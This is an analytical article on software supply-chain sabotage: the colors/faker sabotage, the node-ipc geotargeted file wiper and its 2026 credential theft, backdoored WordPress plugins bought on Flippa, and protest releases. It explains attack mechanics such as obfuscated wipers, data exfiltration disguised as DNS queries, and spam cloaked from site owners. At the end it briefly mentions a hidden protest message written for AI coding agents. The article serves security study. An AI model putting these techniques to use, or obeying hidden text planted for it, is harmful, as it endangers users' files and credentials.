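Users could see at once that something was wrong with the new versions of colors, but they couldn't tell who was responsible. Many suspected that an attacker had hijacked the package, because attackers had taken over three other popular packages, ua-parser-js, coa and rc, in the previous few months.

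Squires pretended to be as puzzled as everyone else. In the GitHub discussion thread *Zalgo issue with v1.4.44-liberty-2 release*, he announced that he had learned of "a zalgo bug" and that a fix was coming. When users asked him to restore the previous version, he claimed to have been up all night and said it would be better to fix the real problem "instead of going back in time". He said he then had to prepare soup for Sunday's church services and would look at the matter again on Monday if he had time.

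He suggested that other maintainers might help, and named three well-known programmers, including Dominic Tarr. According to Ben Josef, none of the three had real access to the project. Another developer replied that he would gladly help, but that Squires seemed to have removed him from the repository. A security notice reproduced by VersionEye suggests that Squires removed other maintainers too, so that they could not repair the package. If so, having a second maintainer did not protect colors, because Squires could remove that person's access.

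### How many projects were affected

Both packages were widely used. Ben Josef reports over 20 million downloads a week for colors and 2 million for faker, while The Register reports 23 million and 2.4 million.

Counts of the projects that depended on colors range from about three thousand to over four million. Most reports used the figure on npm's page, which Ben Josef gives as 18,962 packages. npm counts only packages published on its registry, so that figure leaves out private applications. Ben Josef also reports GitHub's count of projects using colors, which was more than 4 million. OSV's entry gives a figure of only 3,179, attributed to npm, with no explanation for the difference. A 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms's page on the incident lists 29,121 packages and 535,834 code repositories. The often-quoted "almost 19,000" is therefore a fair description of colors' use among npm packages but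 a poor estimate of how many programs contained it.

All these figures measure exposure. A project that depended on colors broke only if someone newly installed or updated it while a harmful version was available and the project's settings accepted that version. When Ben Josef wrote on 9 January, npm had recorded 95,397 downloads of version 1.4.1, less than half a per cent of the package's normal weekly total. 8 January was a Saturday, which probably kept the number down. Nobody seems to have counted the affected apps, though headlines referred to "thousands of apps". CNCF's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer* describes the number of affected users as large but unknown.

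### What npm and GitHub did

GitHub told The Register that it had removed the malicious packages, suspended Squires's account and published a security advisory. It cited the rule against malware in npm's acceptable use policy. Under that reasoning, Squires's ownership of the packages didn't matter, because the rule concerned what they did to the people who installed them. npm had also overruled a maintainer in 2016, though in that case it restored a version rather than removing versions.

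Once npm had removed the bad versions of colors, new installations would use 1.4.0 again, but some teams had not waited for that. Netlify, a web-hosting company, used colors only through other packages, so it had no setting of its own to change. Its developers added colors 1.4.0 as a direct dependency, which erezrokah (2022) explained in *fix* would force the download program to choose the working version.

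The repair of faker was much less complete. Squires had reported a rollback on 6 January, but according to OSV's *GSD-2022-1000008*, the package was still broken after GitHub and npm had locked him out. Sonatype told users to install 5.5.3 by hand. Fluid Attacks' *Removal of functional code in faker.js* (2022) reproduces GitHub's advisory on faker, which dates from 22 March, eleven weeks after the sabotage. Although npm had taken control of event-stream in 2018, it did not give faker to anyone else. Squires still owned both package names in mid-January, according to Sonatype's *faker npm library gets new home*.

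The loss of Squires's account affected more than colors.js and faker.js, as Ben Josef counted about 170 other packages that he had a part in. Writing in *The reports of my death have been greatly exaggerated* in November 2022, Squires complained that he still could not publish updates to any of his packages on npm, and that neither GitHub nor npm had answered his requests to restore his access. He supposed, sarcastically, that he would have escaped the ban if he had given up his Sunday "to work for Microsoft". The ban also affected users, because any package for which he was the only publisher could no longer receive security fixes under its own name.

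### The new faker

A group of engineers whose companies relied on faker forked it, as Squires had told people to do in 2020. By 14 January they had eight maintainers, had merged the other active forks into theirs, and had republished all the old versions on npm as @faker-js/faker. No existing version range pointed to that name, so every project had to switch to the new package deliberately.

They also had to settle who should receive the donations. Sponsors had been paying through Open Collective, a service that holds money for open-source projects. Its executive director told the new team that the funding belonged to the project, not to whoever currently maintained it. The $11,652.69 already in the account went into a separate fund for Squires and the other former maintainer. The new team took over the main account and its remaining monthly sponsors.

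Squires later said that Open Collective "effectively stole" the project's funding without even emailing him. The team said in its announcement that Open Collective had invited him to join the separate fund. Both accounts could be true if the invitation came after the decision, and in both, future donations went to the new team without his consent.

The fork has become much more popular than the original ever was. Snyk's *@faker-js/faker vulnerabilities* listed about 9.9 million weekly downloads for it in May 2026. A month later, the package tracker depscope showed that the original, faker, still had about 1.5 million weekly downloads across all versions and that its latest release was 6.6.6, the empty version. Many of those downloads may be automated installations of older versions that still work, but anyone who installs faker from npm without specifying a version gets the empty one.

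## node-ipc, from the 2022 file wiper to the 2026 account theft

The loop in colors.js stopped any program that loaded it, wherever the user was. Two months later, another npm maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, released an update that targeted computers in Russia and Belarus and could destroy their files. He had created the package, node-ipc, which lets separate programs exchange messages. People and automated systems were downloading it about a million times a week. Miller published the update from his own account, RIAEvangelist, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

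In May 2026, someone released three more harmful versions of node-ipc from the account of a co-maintainer who had published nothing for four years. An outsider had probably taken over the account, but because an insider had sabotaged the package before, investigators had to work out whether one had done so again.

### Six releases in nine days

A wiper is code that destroys files. Node-ipc's March 2022 release history comes mainly from Snyk's *Alert* (2022), which compares each version with the one before it.

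| Version | Released | Effect on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1.1 | 7 March | Wiper that can overwrite files in Russia and Belarus |
| 10.1.2 | About ten hours later | Same wiper |
| 10.1.3 | 8 March, about five hours after 10.1.2 | None, as Miller had removed the wiper |
| 11.0.0 | 8 March, less than four hours after 10.1.3 | Puts a text file with a peace message on the desktop |
| 9.2.2 | 15 March | Same text file |
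| 11.1.0 | 15 March | Same text file |

Version 10.1.2 was almost identical to 10.1.1 apart from its version number. Snyk suggests that Miller may have released it to trigger automatic updates. The latest 10.x release contained the wiper for about fifteen hours in total.

It isn't clear why Miller removed the wiper. Snyk suspects that a complaint on the project's GitHub page prompted him. But an article reposted by The Cyber Post dates the first bug report, by developer Tyler Resch, to 9 March, the day after 10.1.3 came out. If that date is right, Miller withdrew the wiper before anyone publicly reported it.

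A project's version range largely determined which release it received. The range "^10.1.0" would accept 10.1.1 automatically, but most large projects used the older 9.x line, which they considered stable, so their ranges excluded the wiper. For this reason, The Register's *JavaScript library updated to wipe files from Russian computers* concluded that not many people had fetched it. Ordinary ranges also excluded version 11.0.0.

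Version 9.2.2 went much further because Miller had numbered it as a bug fix to the stable line. The command-line tool for Vue.js, a popular framework for building web pages, used node-ipc in two places, with the ranges "^9.2.1" and "^9.1.1". Both accepted 9.2.2, and Vue developers began finding the text file on their desktops on 15 March. (Snyk puts the first of that day's releases at 6:49 in the evening, two hours ahead of UTC. The registry's timestamp for 11.1.0, reproduced by Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, is 04:49 UTC, so Snyk probably wrote evening for morning.)

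The file also reached people who had never used npm. Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, had included node-ipc 9.2.2 in version 3.1 of Unity Hub, the program customers use to manage the engine. Unity removed it the same day and told customers that the file was empty and harmless, though a nuisance.

In 9.2.2, Miller also replaced the package's standard open-source licence with a jokey one that has a rude name, and added colors as a dependency, with a setting that accepted any version. Snyk warned that this would bring in Squires's sabotaged code, but npm had already removed the harmful versions of colors, so new installations should have received a working one.

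### What the wiper did

The wiper started when a program loaded node-ipc. It waited for a random time of up to one second, then continued or stopped at random. If it continued, it used an online service to look up the country of the computer's IP address. If the result included "Russia" or "Belarus", the code went through the folder the program was running in, the two folders above it and then the whole disk. It opened every subfolder it could and replaced the contents of each file with a single heart emoji.

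The files kept their names, so a damaged folder could look normal until someone opened a file in it. The code also ignored errors while overwriting files, so the user saw no message if the computer blocked a change.

Miller had put the wiper in a file whose name suggested it dealt with secure connections. He had written the country names, folder paths and web address in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, so a search of the code for "russia" would have found nothing. But Base64 needs no key, unlike the encryption in event-stream, so anyone who noticed the text could decode it in seconds and see the target. Resch, who uses the name MidSpike on GitHub, published a decoded copy in *CVE-2022-23812*. Snyk thought the encoded text and the connection to an outside service were reason enough for suspicion.

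### The odds of running

The code picked a random number between 0 and 4, rounded it to the nearest whole number, and stopped if the result was greater than 1, so it was more likely to stop than to continue.

The five possible results were not equally likely. Any number from 0.5 up to 1.5 rounds to 1, but only numbers below 0.5 round to 0. The wiper therefore continued whenever the original number was below 1.5, and the probability of that is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%. (Counting two acceptable results out of five would wrongly give 40%.)

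On each load the wiper had a 62.5% chance of stopping. The chance that it had run at least once after *n* loads is therefore 1 − 0.625ⁿ:

| Times a program had loaded node-ipc | Chance that the wiper had run at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 60.9% |
| 3 | 75.6% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 | 99.1% |

This assumes that the computer was in Russia or Belarus, that the location lookup worked, and that the program kept running long enough for the code to finish. A developer may start the same tool dozens of times a day, so the random choice gave very little protection to anyone there who kept using the package.

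The randomness made the wiper harder to catch in a test. A company in Moscow that tried 10.1.1 once on a spare computer before installing it elsewhere would have had a 62.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even with three trials, the chance of missing the damage would have been about 24%. If files went missing on one run but not the next, the staff might reasonably have blamed the computer.

Repeating the test in a country that wasn't targeted would never have damaged any files. One commenter on MidSpike's page asked how developers in the European Union or the United States were supposed to test for a Russian address, and whether anyone tested code for every region in the world. Developers in those places could still have detected the location lookup, which came before the country check and so ran on 37.5% of loads everywhere. A company in Ohio that recorded its programs' network connections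 would have had about a 90% chance of seeing an unexplained request within five loads.

Another commenter, zkyf, tested the code by disabling the random choice, bypassing the country check, and printing the name of each file instead of overwriting it. People could run this version to see which files the wiper would have reached on their own computers. From the test, zkyf concluded that the wiper would have gone through the entire drive.

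### The hidden wiper and the announced message

Miller was much more open about the message than about the wiper. On 8 March he published a new package, peacenotwar, and wrote in its description that it would put a peace message on the user's desktop unless it was already there, "just to be polite". The introductory page for node-ipc 11.0.0 stated that node-ipc now used this package. In the message, a file called WITH-LOVE-FROM-AMERICA.txt, he argued that war is not the answer and asked readers to forgive soldiers who were following orders.

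The introductory page for 10.1.1 did not mention the wiper, though it did ask readers to sponsor Miller.

Version 9.2.2 is harder to classify. The project's page, as MidSpike quoted it, listed 9.2.2 among the versions that used peacenotwar, but hardly anyone reads the page of a package that another tool installs as a bug-fix update. GitLab's *node-ipc behavior change* gives different warnings for different versions. Its warning for 10.1.1 and 10.1.2 describes malicious code, the one for 9.2.2 describes "hidden functionality", and the one for the 11.x versions only advises users to review the changes.

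Other records blur the distinction. The wiper is listed as CVE-2022-23812 in the public catalogue that security companies use to identify flaws, and OSV's *GHSA-97m3-w2cp-4xx6* (2022) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. In the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2022-23812* covers every version from 11.0.0 onwards, even though GitLab's warning about the message ends before 12.0.0. PortSwigger's *NPM maintainer targets Russian users with data-wiping 'protestware'* went further and treated the wiper and peacenotwar as one thing in the "latest stable release". Vue users who read the article could easily have believed that the wiper had been on their computers.

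Security companies still disagreed about the message four years later. Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026) classed 11.0.0 and 11.1.0 as malicious, but StepSecurity's *Active Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) called 11.1.0 clean.

### Miller's defence and Snyk's account

Miller denied that he had done anything destructive. He told ITPro that as far as he knew "no actual computers were harmed", except perhaps by people trying to make his code look worse than it was. He said the only thing that had happened was that a documented and licensed package had added a message of peace to people's desktops (*Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'*). On GitHub he defended peacenotwar as "public, documented, licensed and open source".

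Snyk accused node-ipc's maintainer of destroying files and then of "attempts to hide and restate that deliberate sabotage in different forms". On this view, the peace message was partly meant to hide the wiper.

The code settles much of this dispute. Miller's description is fair for 11.0.0 but leaves out 10.1.1 and 10.1.2, which contained undocumented instructions to overwrite files. The wiper's source was public on GitHub, but he had encoded the parts that would have revealed its purpose. He may have known of no damaged computers, but that would only mean that the wiper had reached no one or that no one had told him. Snyk's claim about a cover story is less certain because it depends on why Miller switched to the message, and he could have had second thoughts.

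Miller also told critics they could stay on a version without the new code, and he presented the episode as a safe demonstration of why teams should pin their dependencies to exact versions. Pinning would have kept both the wiper and the message out of a project that already had a good version. But Unity's customers had installed a finished program, so they had nothing to pin, and a team could not choose to avoid a wiper that Miller had not disclosed. ITPro's *Open source sabotage sparks fears of backlash* reported that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told its staff to stop installing software updates.

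The backlash went beyond criticism of the code. Miller said that someone had "swatted" him, meaning they had made a fake emergency call to send armed police to his home. Resch, who said Miller had banned him from his projects, asked other developers not to threaten anyone.

Unlike Squires, Miller kept publishing his package, releasing version 12.0.0 in August 2024. Snyk had advised developers in 2022 to avoid node-ipc entirely, yet the package's weekly downloads fell only from about 1,055,000 in March 2022 to 822,000 in May 2026.

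### Reports of damage

No first-hand account with checkable evidence shows that the wiper destroyed a particular person's files. A school student claimed that node-ipc had erased a hard drive during a school project. A more widely reported message came from someone who claimed to work for an American non-governmental organisation. The writer said that the organisation ran node-ipc on a server in Belarus and that the wiper destroyed thousands of messages documenting human rights abuses there. ITPro described the report as unconfirmed, and its later article said only that the message purported to come from such an organisation.

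One commenter on MidSpike's page thought the story was fake because the organisation would have needed to install untested code on an important server and keep no backups. Small organisations do make such mistakes, but the timing is a stronger reason for doubt, because the server would have had to install one of two versions outside the stable line within about fifteen hours.

Snyk wrote that the wiper had "definitely impacted" some developers and build systems, but it based this on reports people had posted on public GitHub pages. CNCF's catalogue entry, *npm Library 'node-ipc' Sabotaged with npm Library 'peacenotwar' in Protest*, describes the number of affected users as medium but unknown. That number also includes people who only received the text file. The public evidence is consistent with anywhere from no wiper victims to a few hundred or more.

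### Why an address was a poor guide to the target

Miller called his protest a response to Russia's aggression. The wiper targeted users solely by the country that a location service associated with their internet connection, whether or not they supported the invasion, worked for the Russian government or had any influence over the war.

An opponent of the war in St Petersburg would have lost files, and so would a foreign company with a server in Minsk. The story about the human rights organisation may be false, but the code would have treated such a server as the story describes. A Russian official could have escaped by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Someone outside Russia could have lost files by choosing a Russian VPN connection, or because of an error in the location database.

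node-ipc was a component of programming tools, so programmers were the people most likely to have it on their computers. That made Russian and Belarusian web developers the main group at risk, along with anyone who relied on their servers.

The damage could also have spread to countries the wiper did not target. One commenter pointed out that the wiper might have overwritten files in folders synchronised through OneDrive or Dropbox. If a developer in Russia shared such a folder with a colleague in Germany, the service could have copied the overwritten files to the German computer, even though the wiper would not have run there.

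### The three releases of 14 May 2026

At 14:25 UTC on 14 May 2026, an account named atiertant published node-ipc 12.0.1. Within 55 seconds it had also published 9.2.3 and 9.1.6. Projects with ordinary ranges in the 9.x and 12.x lines could install one of these versions automatically, and so could anyone who installed node-ipc without specifying a version. (Carta adds ranges beginning with 10 and 11, but none of the harmful versions fell within those.)

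All three contained the same hidden code, which ran when a program loaded the package. It collected passwords and access keys for cloud services, private keys for logging in to other computers, and the settings of AI coding assistants, which may also contain keys. It then split the stolen data into small pieces and sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the requests computers make to find the address for a website's name. Companies rarely inspect those requests closely. Socket ran the code in a controlled environment, intercepted the queries and reassembled the stolen archive exactly.

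Published accounts disagree about what triggered the theft. Socket found that the code's check for a particular file path changed how the package presented itself to other code and did not prevent the theft. Likhith claims that the code in 12.0.1 ran only on a computer with that path, while the 9.x versions stole from everyone. But Likhith also reports that the harmful file was identical in all three versions, so it is hard to see how only one could contain such a check. Socket's explanation fits the identical files better, and it means that all three versions were dangerous to ordinary users.

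Socket's scanner flagged the releases within about three minutes, and Semgrep's *Not Your IPC, but node-ipc* (2026) estimates that they were available for about two hours. SafeDep's *Compromised node-ipc on npm* gives a figure of 822,257 downloads a week, which averages about 10,000 every two hours across all versions. Downloads were probably above average on a Thursday afternoon in Europe, but many would have been of older, pinned versions. Likhith's figure of more than 10 million downloads a week is far above SafeDep's, which comes from the registry.

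### How investigators distinguished theft from sabotage

The atiertant account was one of twelve that could publish releases of node-ipc. It had never done so before, and it had published nothing on npm since 29 April 2022, a gap of 1,476 days. The registry's list of owners did not show that the account's holder had disappeared.

The account's contact email used the domain of a software company that seems to have closed. When a company stops paying for its domain, anyone can register it and receive mail sent to the old addresses. Socket credits the security researcher Ian Ahl with first publicly suggesting that the domain's new owner could have asked npm to reset the account's password, received the reset email and logged in. This would not have required breaking into any of the original maintainer's computers.

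Carta found that someone registered the lapsed domain on 10 March 2026, 65 days before the harmful releases, and set it up to receive mail. Snyk's *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026) cites public reports that put the registration on 7 May. Carta's date is probably more reliable because he also gives the registrar and mail settings, but either date leaves enough time for the takeover before the releases. Carta's company, Lupin & Holmes, had warned its clients about the account on 29 April because of the expired domain.

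This is the best evidence of theft, but it is circumstantial. Carta acknowledges that nobody outside npm saw a password reset, and Snyk describes the domain as a lead rather than proof. The original maintainer could have bought back his old domain and published the code himself. But he would have been returning after four years to commit a serious crime under his own name, which seems much less likely than an outsider using a known trick. npm's login records could probably settle who published the code.

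The other clues that the account was stolen are weaker. The malicious code never appeared in the project's GitHub repository, whereas Miller's wiper did. That fits a thief who had access only to npm, but right9ctrl controlled event-stream's repository and still kept the malicious code off GitHub. The code was written to steal credentials, but that doesn't prove an account takeover either, because right9ctrl also used a release to steal, and had permission to publish it.

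SafeDep bases its conclusion on the rapid release of three versions with identical code, which suggests automated tools, and on how little this resembled the maintainer's usual work. But a maintainer can also automate releases, and any sabotage release looks different from the maintainer's honest work. These facts support theft only when combined with the dormant account and the expired domain. On the day of the attack, before Carta's evidence about the domain was widely known, Likhith left open whether the account was "compromised or rogue".

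The evidence against a second protest by Miller is stronger. The releases came from someone else's account, contained no message and did not single out any country. Yet OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), a public database record of the attack, contains conflicting explanations. Its opening summary attributes all three versions to a compromised account, but a later entry from Amazon's automated security service Inspector describes 9.2.3 as protestware "introduced by the maintainer" that checks a computer's location and overwrites files. That describes what Miller did in 2022, so anyone who relied on the entry to count sabotage releases would include the 2026 theft.

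## Projects bought in order to harm their users

Some attackers have bought projects, unlike the stranger who took over event-stream for free in 2018. A buyer gets the same authority to publish releases as a volunteer who offers to help, often along with a brand name and a list of customers.

The best-documented purchases involve WordPress, free software that runs roughly 43 per cent of all websites, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*. Site owners add features such as photo galleries by installing plugins, usually from a directory on WordPress.org that works as a registry. A volunteer Plugins Team reviews each new plugin before it enters the directory, but until mid-2026 nobody consistently checked later updates, which many sites install automatically.

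### The purchases of 2017

Display Widgets let site owners choose which pages showed which sidebar items, and about 200,000 sites used it. Its author, Stephanie Wells, ran a business with her husband, and the plugin was no longer a core part of it. A buyer told her he wanted to take over its development, as Tripwire reported. He signed a contract and paid $15,000 through PayPal on 19 May 2017, according to Wordfence's *The Man Behind Plugin Spam*. (Wordfence sells security software for WordPress.)

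The new owner's first release, on 21 June, downloaded a 38-megabyte location database from another server, and WordPress.org withdrew it two days later, SecurityWeek reported. His second, on 30 June, contained a backdoor that let him publish anything on any site running the plugin, and he used it to publish spam. WordPress.org removed the plugin and let it back in four times in three months, according to Wordfence's *Display Widgets Plugin Includes Malicious Code to Publish Spam on WP Sites* (2017). It removed the plugin for the last time on 8 September. The sellers then urged users on Twitter to uninstall the plugin, but had no way to contact them directly. WP Tavern noted that WordPress did not tell site owners when a plugin left the directory.

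WP Tavern also cautioned that nobody had confirmed why the man bought the plugin. An honest purchase is unlikely, however, because Wordfence's *9 WordPress Plugins Targeted in Coordinated 4.5-Year Spam Campaign* (2017) connects him with nine plugins over four and a half years.

That December, Wordfence found backdoors in four plugins that had been sold, including Captcha, which was active on more than 300,000 sites. Wordfence's *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* reviews the attacks the company had recently uncovered and concludes that in all but one, someone had bought the plugin to attack its users. In a reply to a reader's comment, a Wordfence employee said the known prices ranged from $600 to $15,000. Display Widgets sold for the highest price, which was 7.5 cents per site.

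Such buyers had plenty of people to approach. When Wordfence checked in May 2017, almost half of the plugins in the directory had not been updated for more than two years. Wordfence reproduces a letter from one would-be buyer, who offers to make the plugin work better with the latest WordPress, answer questions on the support forum and add the features users request. A developer who had neglected a plugin would have had little reason to suspect the letter. The offer is much like the one Dominic Tarr accepted for event-stream, except that this buyer also offered money.

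### Essential Plugin goes up for sale

Minesh Shah, Anoop Ranawat and Pratik Jain, who worked in India, built more than thirty free plugins over about a decade, including countdown timers and image sliders, and sold paid versions of some. They traded as WP Online Support and later as Essential Plugin. By late 2024 their sales had fallen by 35 to 45 per cent. The business still had revenue of $91,667 that year and a profit margin of 76 per cent, according to *From Plugin to Payday*, a success story about its sale published by Flippa, the marketplace that arranged it.

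Shah was about to accept one offer when Flippa found another buyer, known publicly only as "Kris", who offered 30 per cent more. The sale closed within six weeks. Flippa gives the price only as six figures. A Flippa listing for an unnamed business that closely matches Shah's shows a price of 3.2 times annual profit, or 2.5 times revenue. Both multiples give a price of roughly $225,000, though the listing may not show what Kris actually paid.

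Estimates of the plugins' reach vary. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* gives 400,000 installations. Patchstack, another WordPress security company, lists 22 affected plugins with rounded-down installation counts that add up to 180,000. Both totals count a site twice if it ran two of the plugins.

### A backdoor labelled as a compatibility check

The main source for what followed is Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, by the company's founder, Austin Ginder. A new account called essentialplugin appeared on WordPress.org on 12 May 2025, and the sellers' account made its last changes over the next four days. On 8 August the new account made its first change, releasing version 2.6.7 of Countdown Timer Ultimate with the note "Check compatibility with WordPress version 6.8.2." The release added 191 lines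 of code, including a backdoor.

Patchstack's analysis of the code agrees with Ginder's but dates the change to September 2025. Patchstack may have examined a different plugin, because the new owner had about thirty to alter. The Next Web reports that the backdoor was in place before Flippa published its success story in July, but later in the same article dates it to August.

The plugins had long contained a module that sent usage statistics to the company's server if the site owner agreed. The buyer added code that made this module request version information from the server and act on the reply, which could specify both a command and the data to use with it. The plugin worked normally as long as the server sent ordinary replies. Because the buyer controlled the server, they could wait as long as they liked before sending a harmful one.

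They waited almost eight months, until 5 and 6 April 2026, when the server began sending commands that made sites download a file whose name differed by one letter from a genuine WordPress file's. The file inserted about six kilobytes of code into wp-config.php, a settings file that WordPress reads whenever it builds a page. This code fetched spam links and fake pages and showed them only to Googlebot, the program that reads websites for Google's search results, so owners who visited their own sites saw nothing wrong. The code found its control server through a record on the Ethereum blockchain, and the attacker could change the address in that record if someone shut the server's domain down.

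### Dating the infection from backups

Ginder became involved when a client passed on a warning from the Plugins Team about Countdown Timer Ultimate. By his own account, WordPress.org had already found the backdoor and sent out an update. He worked out when the sites became infected and who had owned the plugins. InfoQ credits him with discovering the attack, while Wordfence (2026) credits other researchers in its vulnerability database.

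His company backs up its clients' sites every day. He ran a binary search through the backups to find when wp-config.php had grown, comparing its size on eight dates. The file was 3,345 bytes at 04:22 UTC on 6 April and 9,540 bytes a day later.

Those two backups narrow the time of infection to a 24-hour period. Ginder gives a shorter window, ending at 11:06 on 6 April, but doesn't explain how he found the end time. This window of 6 hours and 44 minutes is only the range of times when one site could have become infected, though The Next Web treats it as the period in which the attacker's server was sending out harmful code.

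WordPress.org's statements support the outline of Ginder's account. In *Protect The Shire* (2026), WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote that good plugins "were unknowingly sold to a new author who had malicious intent", and linked to Ginder's article. This confirms the sale and the attack, but it isn't independent evidence for each date. Ginder's title slightly overstates the attack by claiming a backdoor in all the plugins, since one of the twelve he found on his clients' sites lacked the harmful module.

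Melapress' *WordPress Plugin Supply Chain Attacks* reports that he has since uncovered other attacks on WordPress plugins, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. There are therefore probably more cases than the known ones.

### Why the forced update left sites infected

On 7 April the Plugins Team permanently closed all 31 of the account's plugins, so nobody could install them from the directory. The next day the team pushed an update to sites that already had them. The update disabled the code that contacted the buyer's server but did not clean wp-config.php.

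A plugin update normally replaces only the plugin's own files, and wp-config.php belongs to the site. Once the spam code was in that file, it ran without the plugin, so a site could still show spam to Google after its owner installed the update or deleted the plugin. Repairing the file automatically would have been risky, because it differs from site to site and a mistake can take the site offline. Owners had to find the extra code themselves, and it was easy to miss because the attacker had put it on the same line as a normal instruction.

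### Harm without a new release

A week before he wrote about Essential Plugin, Ginder described a milder case involving Widget Logic, another plugin that had changed hands. Under its new owner, it loaded a script from the owner's server that put a sports widget on small businesses' websites. Anchor Hosting found no backdoor or stolen data, but the owner could replace the script at any time with one that copied credit card numbers, without publishing a new version of the plugin. Ginder calls the case an attack, which is a judgement about what the owner could do next. He set up an automatic alert for changes to the script.

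The polyfill.io case of 2024 shows that the danger is not confined to WordPress. Many websites loaded a free script from that domain to help older browsers cope with newer JavaScript. In February 2024 Funnull, a Chinese company, acquired the domain. Andrew Betts, who had created the project but said he had never owned the domain, told websites to remove the script. In June the security company Sansec reported that the script was redirecting some mobile visitors to a betting site, and that more than 100,000 websites used it. The domain's registrar then suspended it. Pinning a version number in the script's address would not have helped, because visitors' browsers fetched whatever the domain's owner sent.

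### What the sellers knew and what they owed

Shah knew something about his buyer, Kris. Flippa describes Kris as an experienced acquirer with a background in cryptocurrency, online gambling marketing and SEO (making websites rank higher in search results). Shah recalled him saying that he wanted "the assets, the traffic, the reputation". Mullenweg's word "unknowingly" still seems fair. Although these details fit a plan to plant search spam with hindsight, plenty of honest marketers have a similar background, and any buyer of a plugin business wants its reputation.

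Kris's identity is still unclear. Flippa's listing puts the buyer in Malta, but the registration of Essential Plugin's website changed in August 2025 to a different name and an address in Zurich. Nobody has shown publicly that the person who negotiated the purchase also wrote the backdoor.

The checks on the deal mostly protected the buyer. Flippa's staff verified the business's revenue, main expenses and traffic, and Flippa advises buyers to look for sellers who have proved their identity. A broker helped make sure Shah received his money. The buyer and seller each had a reason to check that the other wasn't cheating, but the people whose websites ran the plugins had no part in the negotiation.

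Shah arguably owed his users more than Tarr owed the users of event-stream, because he was selling their trust as part of the business. It is less clear what he could have checked. Confirming the buyer's identity would not have protected Display Widgets, whose buyer signed a contract and made a traceable payment. A seller might learn more by asking how the buyer expects to make money from free plugins, though a dishonest buyer could prepare an answer.

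Telling users about the sale would have been easier, and would not have required Shah to judge anyone's character. His company had an email list of about 10,000 people, which it advertised as a selling point of the business. One commenter on Wordfence's 2017 review had just received notice of a sale from a plugin's owner and said he might now look into the buyer.

WordPress.org leaves it to sellers to vet buyers. Its *Plugin Developer FAQ*, last updated on 30 June 2026, warns that the vast majority of unsolicited offers to buy plugins are fraudulent, and advises developers to hand a plugin only to people they have vetted personally. This advice is more useful to someone who receives a letter like the one Wordfence reproduced than to an owner who, like Shah, advertises the business himself.

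### Reviewing buyers or reviewing releases

Ginder's claim that WordPress.org had no mechanism to flag or review changes of ownership is nearly right. According to *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner*, the owner of a plugin with fewer than 10,000 users can transfer it with a few clicks. The owner of a larger one must email the Plugins Team with a reason and the new owner's username. The team may refuse if it doubts that the request came from the real owner. As Taylor (2026) wrote in *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker*, the process verifies that the seller wants to sell but not whether the buyer should be trusted.

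At least four of the Essential Plugin products had 20,000 or more installations, so a formal transfer should have required such an email. No one has publicly reported whether the team received one.

Taylor proposes notifying users of every change of ownership and reviewing the new owner's first change to the code. The review would probably have caught this backdoor, which was in the new account's first change. But it would miss a buyer who started with harmless changes, as right9ctrl did. A buyer could also take over the seller's account, so the registry would have no record of a transfer.

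Reviewers' time is another limit. In May 2026 developers submitted about 700 new plugins a week, and the team did nearly 3,000 first reviews that month, according to *Update on the status of the team* (2026). WordPress.org doesn't publish the number of transfers, but they are probably much rarer than new plugins. The team could therefore probably check the first few releases after each declared sale, though judging a buyer's intentions would be much harder.

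WordPress.org already monitors changes of control for a small group of plugins, those it features or is testing for WordPress itself. In March 2026, dd32's *Featured plugins can't change committers* recorded an update that lets the owners of these plugins choose who may publish code and sends the Plugins Team a copy of each change for review. If those alerts covered every popular plugin, reviewers would at least know which releases deserved a closer look.

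Since the Essential Plugin attack, WordPress.org has concentrated on checking releases instead. On 5 June 2026 it began holding every new version for up to 24 hours before sites could update to it automatically. Developers had been able to choose such a delay since August 2025, according to webhosting.today (2026). Patchstack measured the wait and found that it dropped from about 24 hours to under seven on 16 July. The delay alone would not have stopped a backdoor that lay dormant for eight months.

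During the wait, several AI models and a malware scanner now examine the changes in each release and give it a risk score. On 28 July this review flagged a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 installations, and the Plugins Team closed the plugin before the update system had distributed the harmful version. Because the team had to intervene manually, WordPress.org then made the system automatically block releases with high risk scores (*Automated security review for plugin releases*, davidperez, 2026). The post doesn't specify whether the plugin had changed owners.

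*Automated Security Review*, the handbook page for developers, stresses that the score measures risk and not intent. This approach suits bought plugins well, because reviewers can stop a dangerous release without proving that its owner is dishonest. The system would have had a reasonable chance of catching the Essential Plugin backdoor, whose code visibly let an outside server choose which commands to run. It is less suited to cases like Widget Logic, where the owner can change a script on his own server after the plugin has passed review.

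## Milder protest releases, and one aimed at AI coding agents

Maintainers who add a protest to a package usually want someone to read it, unlike the people who bought WordPress plugins to plant spam, who hid their changes for as long as they could. Many protest releases destroy nothing and just print a few sentences or leave a text file on the desktop, as node-ipc's peacenotwar did. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, wrote a protest for AI programs to read and hid it from people watching the screen.

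### Messages about Ukraine and Gaza

The npm package es5-ext adds functions to JavaScript. In early March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, it gained a script that ran when npm installed the package. The script guessed from the time zone whether the computer was in Russia and, if so, printed a message in Russian. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the message said that the whole world had condemned the invasion and that ordinary people would feel the sanctions more strongly every day. It encouraged readers to download Tor, a browser that helps people get around censorship, and to visit a web page on the subject. Another popular package, styled-components, added a similar script that spring.

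Only people installing packages, mostly programmers, were likely to see the message. But ReversingLabs also found the file containing it in the Windows installer for the messaging app Signal and in a programming tool that Snyk published in August 2023. Signal's users probably never saw the message, because they installed a finished app and had no reason to run npm's setup scripts. Snyk had condemned node-ipc's protest in 2022. Later versions of its tool no longer used es5-ext.

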